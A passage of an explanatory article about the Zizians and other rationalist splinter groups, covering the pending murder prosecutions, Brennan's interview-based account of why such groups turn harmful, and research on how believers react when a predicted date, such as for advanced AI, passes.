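| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death |

Lind, the landlord of the Vallejo site, was about to evict his tenants. Courthouse News reports that Dao asked him to look at a leak, and that someone hit him on the head as he bent down. When he came round, he had a sword through his body and three tenants were standing over him with knives. He shot Borhanian dead. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with the attempted murder of Lind and with the murder of Borhanian, on the theory that they were responsible for her death. Lind survived and was due to testify. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) describes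 the complaint against Snyder, which alleges that he lay in wait for Lind, then 82, and stabbed him to stop him from testifying.

Maland, a border patrol agent, stopped a car Youngblut was driving in Vermont. Prosecutors accuse her of opening fire on him. Another agent wounded her and killed her passenger, Bauckholt. So two of the six dead were members of the group, and prosecutors hold members responsible for killing the other four. New Humanist's count of at least seven deaths probably includes an earlier suicide that some people blamed on the group's practices.

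None of these cases had gone to trial by February 2026, when seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. WHYY's version of the story adds that the court had repeatedly postponed Dao and Leatham's trial. In June prosecutors charged Zajko with murder, burglary and conspiracy. She denies killing her parents.

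Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Keays reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) that the judge held the first hearing in a year in September, complained about the slow exchange of evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November. Youngblut's lawyers say there are reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting, according to Keays's earlier report, *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026).

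Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Moise (2026) reports in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She will represent herself, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). Andy Ngo of The Post Millennial, a partisan site hostile to the group, reports that a judge refused on 24 November to release her before trial.

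### Brennan's explanation

Brennan, a rationalist, wanted to know why a community devoted to clear thinking had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan spoke to ten people connected to Black Lotus, Leverage, the Zizians and similar groups, and to others who remembered the community's early days. Some were Brennan's former partners, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These relationships gave Brennan access to people who would have refused to talk to an outsider, but they also make it harder for Brennan to be impartial.

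Brennan thinks the trouble starts with the Sequences, which may lead readers to conclude that an art of thinking will solve their problems and place them among the few people who shape the future. This idea appeals most to people with serious problems. Many who joined the worst groups were mentally ill, traumatized, short of money or cut off from their families. They hoped to find a wise authority, but found ordinary people whose techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a therapy workbook. Some then went looking for a more impressive teacher.

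Scholars of abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as an excuse for its behavior and look for the real cause in threats, exhaustion and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. They thought the Zizians turned violent because they accepted an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so LaSota had little chance to control him. But Brennan calls any account of life inside the group speculative, since it has no former members to ask.

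The theory, as Brennan reports it, is bad even by its own standards. Someone known never to give in to blackmail may attract fewer blackmailers. But suppose giving in does you 10 units of harm and fighting does you 1,000. Always fighting is then better for you only if your reputation deters more than 99% of the people who would otherwise threaten you. A landlord who wants his rent doesn't know your decision theory, so it can't deter him. The calculation also leaves out the harm that fighting does to the landlord.

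Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", a readiness to pursue goals by unusual means or by breaking rules. Both habits make bad theories more dangerous. Taylor told Brennan that some people who reject mainstream experts still "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". The journalist Io Dodds told New Humanist that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when an argument leads to a monstrous conclusion, and some Zizians may have learned to silence it.

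To people who believe humanity is about to die out, almost any sacrifice can look small beside the chance of helping. Someone whose depression keeps her from working on AI may do anything to cure it. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve wonders once he stopped being depressed, and that his recovery therefore mattered more than any harm to them.

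Brennan's best evidence comes from comparing groups that held similar beliefs. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and out of work when he arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He too thought the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed, but the people around him helped him learn real skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer. Within Leverage, people who worked on a cryptocurrency fared better than people who spent ten hours at a time examining each other's minds. Both comparisons suggest that groups stay healthier when they can learn from the outside world that they have failed. They don't prove it, because people who were already troubled may have been drawn to the long conversations.

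Brennan advises members to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends who aren't rationalists, and to distrust any long chain of reasoning that concludes it's acceptable to hurt someone. Brennan also wants the community to talk more about "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain things even when there is a very good argument for them.

The sociologist Colin Campbell described a similar pattern in 1972. He thought that small cults form and dissolve within a larger "cultic milieu" of people who distrust official knowledge and share ideas excluded from it. Most people in the milieu never join any group. His model fits the rationalists better than the picture of a single sect does, but it still leaves the wider community with some responsibility for the groups that form within it.

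### A missing comparison

Nobody has compared rates of harm among rationalists with rates in similar communities, such as other groups of young programmers, graduate students or Bay Area spiritual circles. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people, but no more dysfunctional.

The killings show how hard it is to judge whether the groups behave like a sect. Americans commit roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 5,000 would have fewer than one in two years, and a community of 50,000 would have about six. Prosecutors attribute four killings to the Zizians over a little more than two years. That is high for the smaller community and low for the larger one, and the right size depends on whether readers count as members. Educated people in their twenties and thirties may also kill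 less often than the national average. And four killings by one tiny group are much stronger evidence about that group than about thousands of people who never met it.

### When the date passes

The best-known study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists sent observers to join the group undercover. In their account, when the flood did not come, the most committed believers began seeking publicity and converts, which they had avoided before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease that discomfort by persuading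 others, because each convert makes the prophecy seem more likely to be true.

Thomas Kelly re-examined the case in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using papers of Festinger's that had long been closed to researchers. He found that the group had looked for converts well before the date, and that most members gave up their beliefs soon after it. Martin herself went on reporting messages from space for decades under another name. Kelly also found that the observers had interfered badly. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and members of the team made up psychic messages. A study in which the researchers helped steer the believers can't support a general law about how believers behave.

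Believers in other failed prophecies have reacted in different ways. After Christ failed to appear on 22 October 1844, many of William Miller's followers drifted away. Some decided that Christ had instead begun a new task in heaven that day, and the Seventh-day Adventist church grew out of their circle.

Yudkowsky offered another explanation in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. After a failure, the least convinced members leave first, so those who remain are more fanatical on average, even if nobody has become more convinced. For example, a group might have five members who are 90% sure of a prophecy and five who are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. The prophecy fails, and everyone's confidence drops by ten points. If the five who are now at 40% leave, the group's average rises to 80%, even though each remaining member is less sure than before.

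Some rationalists, Yudkowsky most of all, have already changed their minds after a predicted date passed without the event, so they will not necessarily cling to their current forecasts if 2027 ends without fully automated AI research, or if the world is still here on 1 January 2030, when Yudkowsky must pay Caplan. The average opinion on Less Wrong afterwards would be a poor guide to whether they had, because the people who lost faith may no longer be there to answer. Someone would have to follow up the people who answered the survey before the date, including those who have left.
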